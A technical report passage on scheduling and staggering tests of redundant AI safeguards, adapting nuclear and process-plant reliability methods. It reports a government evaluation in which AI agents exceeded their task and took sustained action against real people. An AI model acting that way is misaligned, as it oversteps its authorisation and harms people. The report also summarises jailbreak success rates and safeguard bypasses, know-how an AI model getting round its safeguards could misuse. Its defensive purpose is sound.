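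The beta factor is crude for three or more safeguards because it assumes that a shared cause always disables all of them. *Calculation of system reliability metrics* describes a correction that the Norwegian research institute SINTEF uses for systems that need only one working component. The correction multiplies the beta factor by 0.5 for three components and by 0.3 for four.

Analysts can also easily count the benefit of staggering twice. *Exercises 11*, a problem sheet from the same Norwegian university, represents staggering by lowering the beta factor (β) from 5 to 2 per cent, a figure chosen for the exercise. Lowering β in this way and also halving the shared-cause term counts much of the same improvement twice. Krcal and Bäckström warn against a similar mistake, applying a staggering correction to parameters that already include one.

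### A worked example

Suppose two safeguards against the same harm each develop hidden faults at a rate of 1 per cent a month. The developer tests each every six months, and one fault in ten comes from a shared cause. All three figures are invented for illustration.

Shared faults then arise at a rate of 0.1 per cent a month. Each safeguard's own faults arise at 0.9 per cent a month, or 5.4 per cent (0.054) over a full interval.

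| Reason both are down | Same-day tests | Staggered tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate faults in each | 0.054²/3 = 0.097% | 5 × 0.054²/24 = 0.061% |
| One shared fault | 0.001 × 6/2 = 0.300% | 0.001 × 6/4 = 0.150% |
| Total | 0.397% | 0.211% |

With staggered tests, the mean chance that both safeguards are down at once is about 0.21 per cent, compared with about 0.40 per cent with same-day tests, a reduction of 47 per cent. The peak chance halves, from 0.89 to 0.45 per cent. To match the staggered mean with same-day tests, the developer would have to test both safeguards about every three and a half months, which takes roughly 70 per cent more tests.

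Only one fault in ten has a shared cause, but these faults account for about three quarters of the same-day total and 71 per cent of the staggered total. If no faults were shared, the totals would be 0.12 per cent for same-day tests and 0.075 per cent for staggered tests. The shared-cause term exceeds the independent-fault term once the beta factor passes about 4 per cent. A developer who can make only one improvement may therefore gain more from removing a shared cause than from moving a test date. Halving the beta factor to 5 per cent while keeping same-day tests would cut the total to about 0.26 per cent, and staggering the tests as well would cut it to 0.14 per cent.

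A short delay also changes the result only slightly. If the two test dates end up two months apart instead of three, the staggered total rises from 0.21 to 0.23 per cent. With a gap of one month, it rises to 0.29 per cent.

Averaged over many years, joint outages take up 0.40 per cent of the time with same-day tests, or about 35 hours a year, and 0.21 per cent with staggered tests, or about 18 hours a year. Almost every year, however, would have no joint outage. On either schedule, shared faults arise at a rate of βλ a month, and separate faults come to overlap at a rate of [(1 − β)λ]²θ. Together these rates give one joint outage in about 56 years, lasting on average 2.7 months with same-day tests and 1.4 months with staggered ones.

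### Which assumptions are doubtful for AI safeguards

A more elaborate model would not help much with doubtful inputs. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, modelled six versions of a safety system with four methods, from simple equations to simulation, and got very similar results. It matters more whether the model's assumptions hold.

The constant fault rate is the most doubtful of these assumptions. Even for equipment, the 61508 Association calls it only a useful approximation and notes that the rates of similar components often vary by up to a factor of three above or below the norm. *Performance assessment of subsea safety systems subject to heterogeneous failure modes* points out that valves and other moving parts wear, which a constant rate does not account for.

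Unlike valves, which wear out gradually, AI safeguards are more likely to break on particular days, when somebody changes a setting, releases a new model or publishes a new jailbreak. For example, a flag switched off Anthropic's classifiers on contractor traffic. For faults like this, the chance that a safeguard is broken jumps on the day of the change and then stays level until a test, instead of climbing steadily.

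Where faults come mainly from known events, such as new releases, testing soon after each event reduces risk more than spacing tests evenly. Suppose the developer releases a new version every six months, and each release has a 0.6 per cent chance of breaking both safeguards. Over time, this produces as many shared faults as the worked example. If the developer tests both safeguards just before each release, a fault lasts nearly six months, and the average probability that both safeguards are broken is about 0.6 per cent. Moving one of the two tests to the middle of the interval halves this to 0.3 per cent. Moving both tests to the day after the release brings it close to zero without staggering.

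Part of the case for staggering does not depend on a constant fault rate. If every test finds every fault, a joint outage of two safeguards can go undiscovered for as long as θ with same-day tests, but no longer than θ/2 with staggered tests. These limits hold however the faults arise and require no estimate of λ or β, so they are probably the safest part of the theory to apply to AI.

The assumption that λθ is small is also questionable for safeguards that change quickly. At a fault rate of 10 per cent a month and a six-month interval, λθ is 0.6, far above the limit of 0.1. Ignoring shared causes, the approximate formulas give a mean probability that both safeguards are broken of 12 per cent for same-day tests and 7.5 per cent for staggered ones. The exact exponential gives 7.8 and 5.3 per cent. Staggering still cuts the mean, but by about 32 per cent instead of 37.5. At that fault rate,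 each safeguard has a 45 per cent chance of being broken by the end of the interval, so the developer should be testing more often anyway.

Assuming that tests are perfect does the most harm when the fault is shared. The halving of the shared-cause term relies on what Krcal and Bäckström call the perfect testing assumption, under which a pass for one component rules out every shared failure that involves it. Bäckström and colleagues caution that if this does not hold for the real equipment, "we might take undeserved credit for testing". The next section explains how the comparison also changes when tests miss some faults or when automatic self-checks find faults between tests.

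With AI safeguards, one safeguard's test could easily miss a fault that affects both. Suppose a bad update stops both a classifier and an action monitor from working on one kind of traffic, but only the monitor's test covers that traffic. The classifier then passes its test, and the fault lasts until the monitor's next test. The average wait is θ/2, the same as with same-day tests. In the worked example, if only one of the two tests could detect the shared faults, staggering would lower the total from 0.40 to 0.36 per cent, a reduction of 9 per cent instead of 47. Before relying on the larger figure, a scheduler should check that each safeguard's own test would expose every shared cause in the inventory.

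There is no obvious source for estimating the beta factor for AI safeguards. The correlations in the previous section cannot be used for this, because they describe the errors of working models. Until a developer has records of safeguards breaking together, it makes sense to try several values. In the example, a beta factor of 1 per cent gives a risk of 0.15 per cent for same-day tests and 0.09 per cent for staggered ones, and a beta factor of 30 per cent gives 0.96 and 0.49 per cent. The size of the risk is very uncertain, but under the other assumptions staggering removes 40 to 50 per cent of it across that range.

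Repair may take much longer than the model allows. A bad setting can be reversed in minutes, but retraining a classifier could take weeks. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a case with two components, a yearly test and a repair that takes a month. If the operator switches off both components during any repair and keeps the plant running, repairs leave it unprotected for 57 times as long as hidden faults do. In the AI example, taking a month to repair each shared fault with the AI model still in use would add 0.1 percentage points to the total for either schedule, bringing the totals to 0.50 and 0.31 per cent. Suspending the AI model during the repair would avoid this increase.

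The last difference is how often the system needs its safeguards. Brissaud and Oliveira use the mean for safety functions that a plant needs no more than once a year. A popular chatbot may receive dangerous requests every day. If they arrive evenly, the mean still gives the share that arrive when no safeguard is working. But when one dangerous answer is enough to cause the harm, an outage of six weeks may be almost as bad as one of twelve, and the number of outages matters more than their length. Staggering helps more against harms that take months of the model's help, because a shorter outage can end that help too early.

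## Setting the test interval when tests miss some faults

The worked example assumed a six-month test interval. Testing more often finds hidden faults sooner, but a safeguard gives no protection while it is out of service for a test. The standard formula for the best interval balances the protection lost to hidden faults against the protection lost to testing. It assumes that each test finds every fault, which is rarely true for AI safeguards.

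### The interval that balances faults and tests

Suppose each test takes a safeguard out of service for a time τ, and the tests are *T* apart. Testing then uses up τ/*T* of the safeguard's time, and hidden faults disable it for an average share of λ*T*/2. Its mean unavailability, the share of time it isn't working, is about

λ*T*/2 + τ/*T*.

A longer interval raises the first term and lowers the second. The sum is smallest where its slope, λ/2 − τ/*T*², is zero, which gives

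*T* = √(2τ/λ).

With λ at 1 per cent a month and τ at one day, the best interval is about 77 days. The safeguard is then down 2.6 per cent of the time, half from hidden faults and half from tests.

Karimi, Rasmussen and colleagues (1978), in *Optimization of Test Intervals for Standby Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, credit this formula to an engineer named Jacobs. They compared it with fuller models for an emergency diesel generator that fails three times per 100,000 hours and takes an hour and a half to test. The formula gives a best test interval of 13 days, and a model that includes repair time gives 14. The exact choice makes little difference near the best interval, since the generator's unavailability was 1.00 per cent at 14 days and 1.07 per cent at 10 or 20. In the simple formula, halving or doubling the best interval raises mean unavailability by a quarter.

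A plant that can accept more than the minimum unavailability can test much less often. For a goal of 2 per cent, Karimi and colleagues found that a test every 52 days was enough. They also warn against assuming a high failure rate as a precaution, because the extra tests take the generator out of service more often. If each test had a 5 per cent chance of breaking the generator, the lowest unavailability would be 2.5 per cent, so no interval would meet the goal.

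Karimi and colleagues found that the best test interval for one component is generally not the best for a system with backups. Two safeguards with staggered tests illustrate this. While one is being tested, the other has a λ*T*/2 chance of a hidden fault. Each interval includes two tests, so testing adds 2 × τ/*T* × λ*T*/2 = λτ to the share of time without protection. Because the interval cancels out, this addition is 0.03 per cent in the example whether the tests are weekly or yearly. A developer who always leaves one safeguard running can therefore test as often as money and staff allow, provided the tests don't break anything.

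Some AI tests are themselves risky. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, AI agents in one of the institute's cyber evaluations went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute reported the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It could not resume most evaluation work until around 1 October. A developer relying on one of those tests in September would have missed the test date.

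### Faults that a routine test cannot find

Test coverage, *c*, is the share of possible faults that a scheduled test can find. The remaining faults accumulate until a fuller test finds them or the developer replaces the safeguard. If routine tests are *T* apart and full tests are *F* apart, the mean unavailability, leaving out the time spent on tests, is

*c*λ*T*/2 + (1 − *c*)λ*F*/2.

Suppose a routine test every six months detects 70 per cent of faults, a full test runs every 24 months, and λ is still 1 per cent a month. Faults that the routine test can detect leave the safeguard broken for 0.7 × 0.01 × 3, or 2.1 per cent, of the time. Faults that it misses add 0.3 × 0.01 × 12, or 3.6 per cent. The missed faults are therefore only 30 per cent of all faults but cause nearly two thirds of the lost time. When the safeguard passes its third routine test, at 18 months, there is still a 5.4 per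 cent chance that it is broken.

| Schedule | Testable faults | Other faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.10% | 3.60% | 5.70% |
| Routine test every 3 months | 1.05% | 3.60% | 4.65% |
| Routine test every month | 0.35% | 3.60% | 3.95% |
| Full test every 12 months | 2.10% | 1.80% | 3.90% |
| Coverage raised to 90% | 2.70% | 1.20% | 3.90% |

Monthly testing requires 23 routine tests in two years instead of three, but it helps slightly less than making one of those three a full test.

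It also helps to vary which part of the test is left out. Suppose the routine test can cover only 70 per cent of the faults, but the developer never skips the same part twice in a row. Each test then finds the faults that the previous one missed, and the total falls from 5.70 to 4.35 per cent without any more tests.

Tests can also miss faults by chance, for example when testers run out of time just before finding a flaw. Repeating the test can catch these faults, but not those it always misses. If each test has a 70 per cent chance of finding any given fault, the best interval in the first example shrinks from 77 days to 57. If the test instead always misses the same 30 per cent of faults, the best interval grows to 93 days, because each test causes as much downtime as before but finds fewer faults. A developer should therefore find out why the tests are missing faults before testing more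 often.

*Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer, 2010) shows how to estimate coverage from test records. Its example uses four years of records from four sites, each with six oxygen sensors. Staff inspected the sensors every three months and tested them fully once a year. The inspections found 16 failures and the full tests found 35, so the inspections found 31 per cent of the total. This understates coverage, because a full test also picks up recent failures that another inspection would have caught. The inspections covered only the first nine months of each year, so Brissaud and colleagues multiply by 12/9 and estimate the coverage at 42 per cent.

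Even at that coverage, the inspections cut the system's mean probability of failure fivefold, from 1.03 to 0.21 per cent. The effect is large because the system fails only when five of the six sensors have failed, so a small improvement in each sensor compounds. Moving the inspections from months 3, 6 and 9 to months 4.8, 7.8 and 10.1 cut the mean by a further 10 per cent and the peak by more than 25 per cent. Later inspections help because by then the sensors have accumulated faults that only the full test can find, which leaves the system less margin. Even spacing is best for a single safeguard because it has no backups to lose.

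### What incomplete tests do to staggering

Contini and colleagues repeated their comparison of test patterns, this time with incomplete tests. They kept the same six-month interval and fault rate, and assumed no shared causes of failure.

| Test coverage | Two components, sequential | Two components, staggered | Reduction | Reduction for three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.016% | 0.010% | 38% | 69% |
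| 90% | 0.024% | 0.020% | 16% | 39% |
| 70% | 0.058% | 0.055% | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.113% | 0.111% | 2% | 3% |

The benefit of staggering shrinks quickly as coverage falls, because moving a test doesn't affect the faults it can't find. Contini and colleagues conclude that staggering has no practical advantage when tests are incomplete. That seems too strong at 90 per cent coverage, especially with three components, but it is fair at 70 per cent. With two components and 70 per cent coverage, staggering removes 5 per cent of the risk, while raising coverage to 90 per cent removes 58 per cent even if the tests stay on the same day.

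In their model, faults outside the test's coverage remain until a full test or the end of the equipment's service. A developer that runs full tests can stagger those as well. Suppose two safeguards have the rates and intervals used above, 70 per cent coverage and no shared causes. With all tests on the same days, both safeguards are down together 0.40 per cent of the time. Moving one safeguard's whole calendar by nine months, full tests included, lowers this by 26 per cent, to 0.29 per cent. So staggering can still be worth doing with incomplete tests if it includes the full ones. Raising coverage to 90 per cent helps more here too, lowering the figure to 0.19 per cent with same-day tests.

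### Automatic self-checks

Some equipment checks itself continuously and raises an alarm when it finds a fault, so scheduled tests have to find only the faults that these checks miss. When Contini and colleagues let self-checks catch 90 per cent of faults, the mean for two components fell almost a hundredfold, from 0.016 to 0.00017 per cent. Staggering the tests lowered the mean by a further 35 per cent. When self-checks caught 99 per cent of faults, staggering lowered it by 27 per cent, and when they caught every fault, staggering had no benefit because there was nothing left for the scheduled tests to find.

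Few real self-checks are that complete. In *Technical Specification Surveillance Interval Extension Using Self-Diagnostics*, Muhlheim, Coles and colleagues (2023) studied whether digital equipment in American nuclear plants could be tested less often because it checks itself. They propose that a risk analysis credit self-checks only for faults that staff can detect, diagnose and recover from in time. If this doesn't justify a longer interval for a whole test procedure, they suggest splitting the procedure and extending the interval for only some of the functions it covers. They note that self-checks cannot replace every existing test.

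An AI developer could build a self-check that sends a harmless marked request through the live system every few minutes. The classifier should always block this request, so the check raises an alarm if an answer comes back. This would probably have exposed Anthropic's switched-off classifiers within minutes, but only if the request had gone through the contractor platforms. A developer therefore needs a check on every route people use to reach the model.

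Such a check would find almost every classifier that is switched off or disconnected, but almost no new jailbreaks, because it sends the same known request each time. Calling it "90 per cent coverage" would hide this difference. Once the check is running, skilled testers can spend their time on the faults it cannot find.

### How much AI safeguard tests miss

Nobody can state the coverage of an AI safeguard test as a percentage, because nobody has a list of all the ways past a safeguard. But there is good evidence that tests miss a lot. The AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Developers presumably trusted the safeguards when they released these models. According to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article in The Indian Express, the institute's testers took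 about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips.

The result of a test depends heavily on how long the testers try. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's attack team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Suppose this time follows an exponential distribution with these averages. A one-hour test would then find a way past the earlier safeguards more than 99 per cent of the time, but past the later ones only 13 per cent. The later safeguards are much better, but passing the one-hour test is weak evidence that nobody can get past them. Testers would need about 16 hours for a 90 per cent chance of finding the flaw. A developer who keeps the length of its tests fixed while its safeguards improve will therefore see more passes, but each pass will be weaker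 evidence that the safeguards have no flaw.

Passing a test for one harm is also little evidence that a safeguard will pass for another. Davies puts the time needed to get help with biological misuse at about five hours, and the time needed to get other harmful content at ten minutes.

The choice of attacks also affects how many faults a test finds. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes how the non-profit tested four leading models with 1,000 attacks assembled at random from published techniques and 500 assembled with expert guidance. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area of risk. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the expert-guided ones were universal jailbreaks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random attacks and 231 of the expert-guided ones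 were.

Random testing thus found 14 per cent of the known jailbreaks on one model and 7 per cent on the other. These percentages aren't quite test coverage, since many of the jailbreaks may exploit the same weakness. One successful jailbreak is also enough to fail a safeguard, so random testing would have failed both models. The percentages matter more for repairs, because a developer who fixed only what random testing had found might leave most of the other jailbreaks working. The usual assumption that a repair leaves the safeguard as good as new would then be wrong.

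FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in the other two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It built its attacks from published techniques, so other kinds of attack might still work. In June 2026, before FAR.AI published its results, Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, the model then identified several software vulnerabilities.

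Anthropic disputes that this was a failure. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company argued that the technique was fairly basic, that people could get the same results from other models, and that it revealed no weakness in the safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic describes the results as routine defensive security work, but says it still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The Amazon report and FAR.AI's result are compatible, because a technique that unlocks one kind of behaviour isn't universal and Anthropic had changed the classifier in the meantime. A schedule that records only "passed" would omit both facts, so each entry should record what the testers were looking for and which version they tested.

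Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, can find faults that a company's own tests miss. The Frontier Model Forum notes that in-house teams know how a system was built but may have organisational blind spots. A bounty can also run all year, so it has no test date to stagger. But a month without reports does not count as a passed test, because nobody knows how hard people looked. Paid searches like Anthropic's, which took weeks to months, are too slow to catch a switched-off filter.

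### When to change the content of tests instead of their dates

Suppose a shared cause, such as a bad update, breaks both of two redundant safeguards. Each safeguard gets a routine test every six months, which can recognise 70 per cent of such faults, and a full review of both every 24 months finds the rest. If the two routine tests use the same methods, they miss the same 30 per cent. If they use unrelated methods, both miss only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. The table shows how long a joint outage lasts on average before a test reveals it.

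| Content of the two routine tests | Same-day tests | Staggered tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 5.7 months | 4.7 months |
| Different | 3.8 months | 3.0 months |

Changing the content saves 1.9 months, and changing the dates saves about one. In general, different content shortens the average outage by *c*(1 − *c*)(*F* − *T*)/2, and staggering shortens it by *cT*/4. Different content is therefore worth more whenever coverage is below

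1 − *T*/(2(*F* − *T*)),

which is 83 per cent in this example. If no full review ever takes place, different content is worth more at any coverage short of 100 per cent.

A simple test on the right route has close to 100 per cent coverage of switched-off filters and broken connections, so when it is run matters more than what it contains, and an automatic check is better still. For new attacks, evidence from the AI Security Institute and FAR.AI suggests that coverage is often well below 83 per cent, though nobody has measured it. For these attacks, a developer should vary the testers, methods, harms and routes into the system before worrying about when to test.

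The calculation assumes that the faults one test misses are unrelated to those the other misses, so the benefit will be smaller if both teams work from the same list of published attacks. An inexpensive precaution is to give the two safeguards different test plans and swap the plans in the next round. Each safeguard's next test then covers some of what its last one left out.

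## How nuclear and process plants schedule tests of redundant equipment

American nuclear plants keep emergency diesel generators to power their safety equipment when the grid fails. A plant often has two where one would be enough, so its operators face the same scheduling problem as a developer with two redundant safeguards. They follow one rule for when to test each generator and another for what to do with the second when the first fails.

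The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues every plant with legally binding operating rules called technical specifications. *Technical Specification Surveillance Requirement Frequency Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants* (Nguyen and Kitzmiller, 2016) reports that the test frequencies in these rules range from every few hours to every ten years. Some of these frequencies apply "on a staggered test basis", a phrase that is easy to misread.

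### The staggered test basis

In the NRC's standard technical specifications, a frequency on a staggered test basis is the interval between the test of one component and the test of the next. If a function has *n* components, the plant tests one in each interval, so it tests each component once every *n* intervals. For two generators, "31 days on a staggered test basis" means that the plant tests each generator every 62 days.

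Mankamo's 1993 report for the International Atomic Energy Agency, *Risk based optimization of technical specifications for operation of nuclear power plants*, uses "staggered" as the earlier sections do, with the stated interval separating consecutive tests of the same component. The calendar shows three ways to test generators A and B under a rule containing "31 days".

| Day | Each every 31 days, same day | Each every 31 days, spread evenly | 31 days on a staggered test basis |
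|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A | A |
| 16 | – | B | – |
| 32 | A and B | A | B |
| 47 | – | B | – |
| 63 | A and B | A | A |

The staggered test basis needs half as many tests as either of the other calendars. A fault that disables both generators can stay hidden for at most 31 days, as with same-day tests. But a fault in a single generator can last twice as long, and by the earlier formulas, the chance that two separate faults overlap is two and a half times as high as with same-day tests.

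The difference grows with the number of components. Nguyen and Kitzmiller list a rule to check the response time of the reactor shutdown system every 18 months on a staggered test basis. If that system has four channels, each channel is tested only once every six years.

Many rules give only a test interval. According to Mankamo's report, they often don't specify how to time the tests relative to each other, so the people who do the testing decide. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, explains that generator tests are staggered to keep backup power available during a test. He adds that plants choose their own pattern for equipment outside the technical specifications, so a single plant may use several patterns.

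### Checking the second generator within 24 hours

An operator learns less about the other generator from a failed test than from a passed one. A pass rules out any shared fault that the test can detect. But *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, a comparison of aerospace and nuclear practice by Stott, Britton and colleagues, points out that if generator A fails, the operator can't tell whether B has failed too without checking it.

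The technical specifications therefore require a plant that finds one generator inoperable to check the other within 24 hours, Degonish notes. Under the standard wording, the plant can either start the other generator or establish that it doesn't share the fault. Ruling out a shared fault avoids a needless start when the cause is plainly local, but it relies on a correct diagnosis within a day.

If a shared fault disables both generators on day 10 of the staggered test basis calendar, the plant finds the fault when it tests B on day 32 and repairs B the same day. That repair ends the joint outage after 22 days, whether or not anyone checks A. Without a follow-up test, A stays broken until day 63, so the plant relies on one generator for 31 days while its records list both as working. With a follow-up test, that period is at most one day.

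The reduction in average risk is small if repairs are quick. In the earlier worked example of two AI safeguards, leaving the second one broken for another three months after a shared fault would add less than 0.005 percentage points to the 0.21 per cent average chance that both are down, because the repaired safeguard is unlikely to fail again in that time.

When repairs are slow, it is far more important to test the second safeguard after the first fails, because the second may be the only protection until the repair is finished. In the same example, when one safeguard is due for its test, the other has about a 3 per cent chance of being broken. If the first fails its test, that chance rises to about 8 per cent. A developer who then spends a month retraining the first safeguard without testing the second has the same 8 per cent chance of starting that month with no protection. Testing the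 second would show whether to suspend the AI model during the retraining.

### One set of failure records, several probabilities

Analysts use records of past failures to estimate how often both generators fail together. Degonish, of the power company Vistra, shows that the estimate depends on how plants ran the tests that produced those records. His published estimates of the chance that two generators both fail to start range from 1.27 to 3.22 in 100,000.

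All of them use the same data. American records contain about 145 cases in which a single generator failed to start and one in which both generators at a plant failed to start. Degonish uses 2.22 in 1,000 as the chance that any given generator fails to start. The remaining step is to estimate how much of that chance comes from shared causes.

If plants test both generators on one occasion, each round of tests has one chance to reveal a joint failure. If they stagger the tests and follow up failures, each round has two chances, because either generator's test can reveal it. One recorded joint failure from staggered tests therefore implies half the underlying probability that one from non-staggered tests would, and Degonish counts it as half an event. He also tries a formula designed for staggered records, which requires him to count each joint failure from non-staggered tests as two events.

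He then combines these counts with a prior, a starting estimate based on many kinds of equipment, which adds the equivalent of 0.47 joint failures and 22.4 single failures.

| Tests assumed to have produced the records | Formula | Joint failure counts as | Published estimate, per 100,000 | Estimate recalculated from his equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-staggered | Non-staggered | 1 | 1.91 | 3.82 |
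| Staggered | Non-staggered | ½ | 1.27 | 2.53 |
| Non-staggered | Staggered | 2 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Staggered | Staggered | 1 | 1.93 | 1.93 |

The last column differs because two of the published figures appear to omit a factor of two. The non-staggered equation includes this factor because a joint failure is one event but counts as two generator failures, and those two figures are half what the equation gives. With the factor restored, the range is 1.93 to 3.82 in 100,000.

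With the correction and without the prior, both formulas give 3.0 in 100,000 for non-staggered records and 1.5 in 100,000 for staggered ones. This supports the correction, because the formulas are two ways of calculating the same quantity and should agree. They disagree in the table only because Degonish adds the same prior to counts that mean different things.

A single joint failure is also very little evidence. The recalculated estimate in the first row would have been about two thirds lower if the records had contained no joint failures, and more than twice as high if they had contained three. Chance could therefore change the result more than the choice of test scheme does.

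The range also doesn't measure what a plant would gain by staggering its tests. Stott and colleagues call the lower estimate from the standard staggered method an artefact of the model's assumptions. Analysts at NASA's Constellation spaceflight programme couldn't agree on which assumption to use, so the team responsible for each part chose its own. A design could then look safer than its rival only because its analysts had assumed staggered tests. Stott and colleagues recommend the non-staggered method for every design, whatever its test schedule. They accept that staggering may have real benefits that the model doesn't include, for instance because different people run the tests.

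Degonish also recommends using only the non-staggered formula, but he would adjust the counts where analysts can show that the records came from staggered tests, as they can for generators. The general records don't include which pattern a plant used. An AI developer who wants to estimate a beta factor later should therefore record, for each joint failure, when each safeguard was last tested and whether a follow-up test found the failure.

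### Faults that the regular tests could not find

Most of the evidence so far concerns when to test, but the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Provision Against Common-cause Failures by Improving Testing* (2022) examines what the tests covered. It draws on a database, pooled by nuclear organisations in twelve countries, of about 1,800 events in which a shared cause affected several components. Analysts picked out 71 events that seemed to involve inadequate testing and kept 59 after review. In eight of the 59, every component in the group had failed completely, and four of those eight involved diesel generators.

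| How the plant found the fault | Events |
|---|---|
| Unscheduled test | 14 |
| Maintenance or a related test | 12 |
| Test during the annual overhaul | 11 |
| Test during operation | 10 |
| Inspection on foot | 4 |
| Real demand for the equipment | 3 |
| Monitoring in the control room | 2 |
| Not recorded | 3 |

Only three faults were discovered because the plant needed the equipment. In a separate count, the analysts marked 20 of the events as found outside planned tests and inspections. Some plants checked their equipment after hearing of a failure elsewhere. In one such case, an unscheduled test revealed a valve stuck by its coating, and the plant then found similar coatings on other valves. Nineteen events affected several reactors, which is a reason to extend follow-up checks beyond the system where the first fault appeared.

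The most common weakness, in 33 events, was poor quality control of the procedures for testing, maintenance or modification. In 18 events, staff hadn't properly confirmed that equipment worked after a test, repair or modification. In 16, the test covered too little, and in nine, staff performed it badly. Some events had more than one weakness.

Several of the faults lasted for years, and simple improvements would often have found them. At one plant, the batteries couldn't supply enough power in some operating modes, and nobody noticed for more than 24 years because no test covered those modes. At another, wrong valve settings limited the flow from both pumps for 14 years, until a full test revealed the problem. The plant then added the settings to its routine checks.

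In a third case, staff replaced both sensors that measured the level in a tank but didn't update the calibration procedure, so neither sensor could measure the level correctly. The routine test missed this because it only simulated draining the tank, whereas actually draining it would have revealed the fault.

Test equipment can itself be the shared cause. One plant set the opening pressure of its safety valves too low because its test equipment used a wrong scaling factor. It discovered the error only when it replaced the equipment and changed the test method. Under the NRC's inspection procedure *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk* (2026), if a measuring instrument fails its calibration check, inspectors should assess whether the plant has gone back to every test that used the instrument. A developer who finds an error in a set of test attacks likewise needs to know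 which earlier passes relied on that set.

The agency concludes that no event resulted from an inadequate test interval, but it contradicts this by describing the stuck valve's one-year interval as too long. The conclusion is also little evidence about common-cause failures in general, because the analysts were looking for faults that regular tests couldn't detect. Rescheduling the same tests would rarely have helped with those faults, however.

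### Changing test frequencies on risk grounds

Under a voluntary programme, an American nuclear plant can move most of its test frequencies out of the technical specifications and into a document that it controls. The plant can then change those frequencies without asking the NRC each time, provided it follows a method that the NRC has approved. The specifications still list what the plant must test.

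That method limits how much risk a change may add. If the plant's risk model includes the equipment, a longer test interval must raise the estimated frequency of reactor core damage by less than one in a million per year. If the model doesn't include it, the limit is ten times lower. All of a plant's changes together must add less than one in 100,000 per year. The limits for large early releases of radioactive material are each ten times lower than those for core damage.

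Nguyen and Kitzmiller, who work for the reactor supplier Westinghouse, describe a proposal to test reactor trip breakers every six months instead of every two months. These breakers cut the power that holds up the control rods, so that the rods fall and shut down the reactor. The analysts tripled the estimated chance that a breaker would have failed, including failures from shared causes, and cut the estimated time lost to testing to a third. The calculated core damage frequency rose by 0.4 in a million per year, which was within the limit.

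The method also calls for a more pessimistic calculation. When the analysts tripled the failure probabilities again, the increase was 1.8 in a million, above the limit. They still judged the change acceptable, citing safety margins, industry experience and the breakers' operating conditions. The method allows analysts to justify exceeding the limit in this calculation if the main estimate meets it.

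Under the NRC's procedure, a panel that includes the plant's test coordinator and a specialist in the subject must approve each change, and the plant must monitor the equipment afterwards. The plant can lengthen the same interval again only after the equipment passes three tests in a row, or two if the interval is longer than six months. Those passes by themselves are weak evidence that the equipment is reliable, because equipment that fails one test in five would still pass three in a row about half the time. But the requirement slows repeated extensions and gives the plant time to notice a problem.

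NRC inspectors also look for "preconditioning", which means adjusting equipment before or during a test in a way that makes it pass. This hides the equipment's earlier condition. Redeploying a classifier just before testing it could hide a fault in the same way, because the new deployment might correct a setting that had been wrong for months.

Mankamo suggests combining a longer test interval with staggering where shared causes of failure dominate but the system is already reliable enough. With two components, doubling each one's interval and staggering the tests halves the number of tests without changing the average length of a shared outage. Mankamo warns that standard risk models don't account for how a plant times its tests relative to each other, so analysts have to add this effect themselves.

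### When there are too many components to stagger

Staggering the tests of every component separately becomes impractical when there are many components. *Multi-Group Staggered Tests for Highly Redundant Systems* considers the system that shuts down a boiling water reactor, where shared causes account for most of the risk. It proposes dividing the components into groups, testing each group together and staggering the groups, and it finds that this reduces the risk from shared failures. It uses the example of a routine test in which operators move every withdrawn control rod by at least one notch.

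A few groups provide most of the benefit. By the rule given earlier for shared faults, two groups halve the average outage and four cut it by three quarters, so hundreds of separate dates could remove at most the remaining quarter. But if all the components from one manufacturer are in one group, the other groups' tests won't reveal a fault that affects only those components. Spreading similar components across the groups avoids this.

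In Mankamo's report, staggering the tests of a reactor protection system's four channels cut the average chance of system failure to about a third of what it was when the channels were tested one straight after another. Testing them in two staggered pairs cut it to about half. Both reductions were larger where the main danger was staff making the same mistake on several channels (see the next section). The calculation leaves out some drawbacks of staggering, such as the extra preparation for each test session and the boredom of crews who repeat a test that rarely reveals a fault.

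The two Forsmark reactors in Sweden described in the same report had four diesel generators each. Staff started every generator once a week and also ran it under load in every fourth test. They thought this was too often, so analysts studied the generators' records from 1981 to 1987. The analysts proposed testing each generator every two weeks, with a load run in every second test, and staggering the generators in pairs.

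The proposal halved the number of tests by dropping only the simpler start tests, and kept each generator's load run at one every four weeks. At least one generator would still be tested every week, so a shared fault that a start test could detect would be no harder to find in time. When the report appeared in 1993, the new schedule was on trial on one generator and the regulator had not yet made a final decision.

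### What IEC 61508 leaves to the plant

Chemical works, refineries and other process plants use electronic systems that shut down equipment when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. Many engineers assess these systems with IEC 61508, which does not discuss test patterns. A plant can therefore choose a test interval, calculate an acceptable result and still have no rule for setting the test dates.

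Practical constraints often determine whether a plant staggers its tests. A plant may be able to close some shutdown valves fully only when production has stopped, so their full tests happen during the same planned shutdown. Staff can stagger the tests of components that can be tested during production, and the 61508 Association's guidance provides the figures for calculating the effect of staggering.

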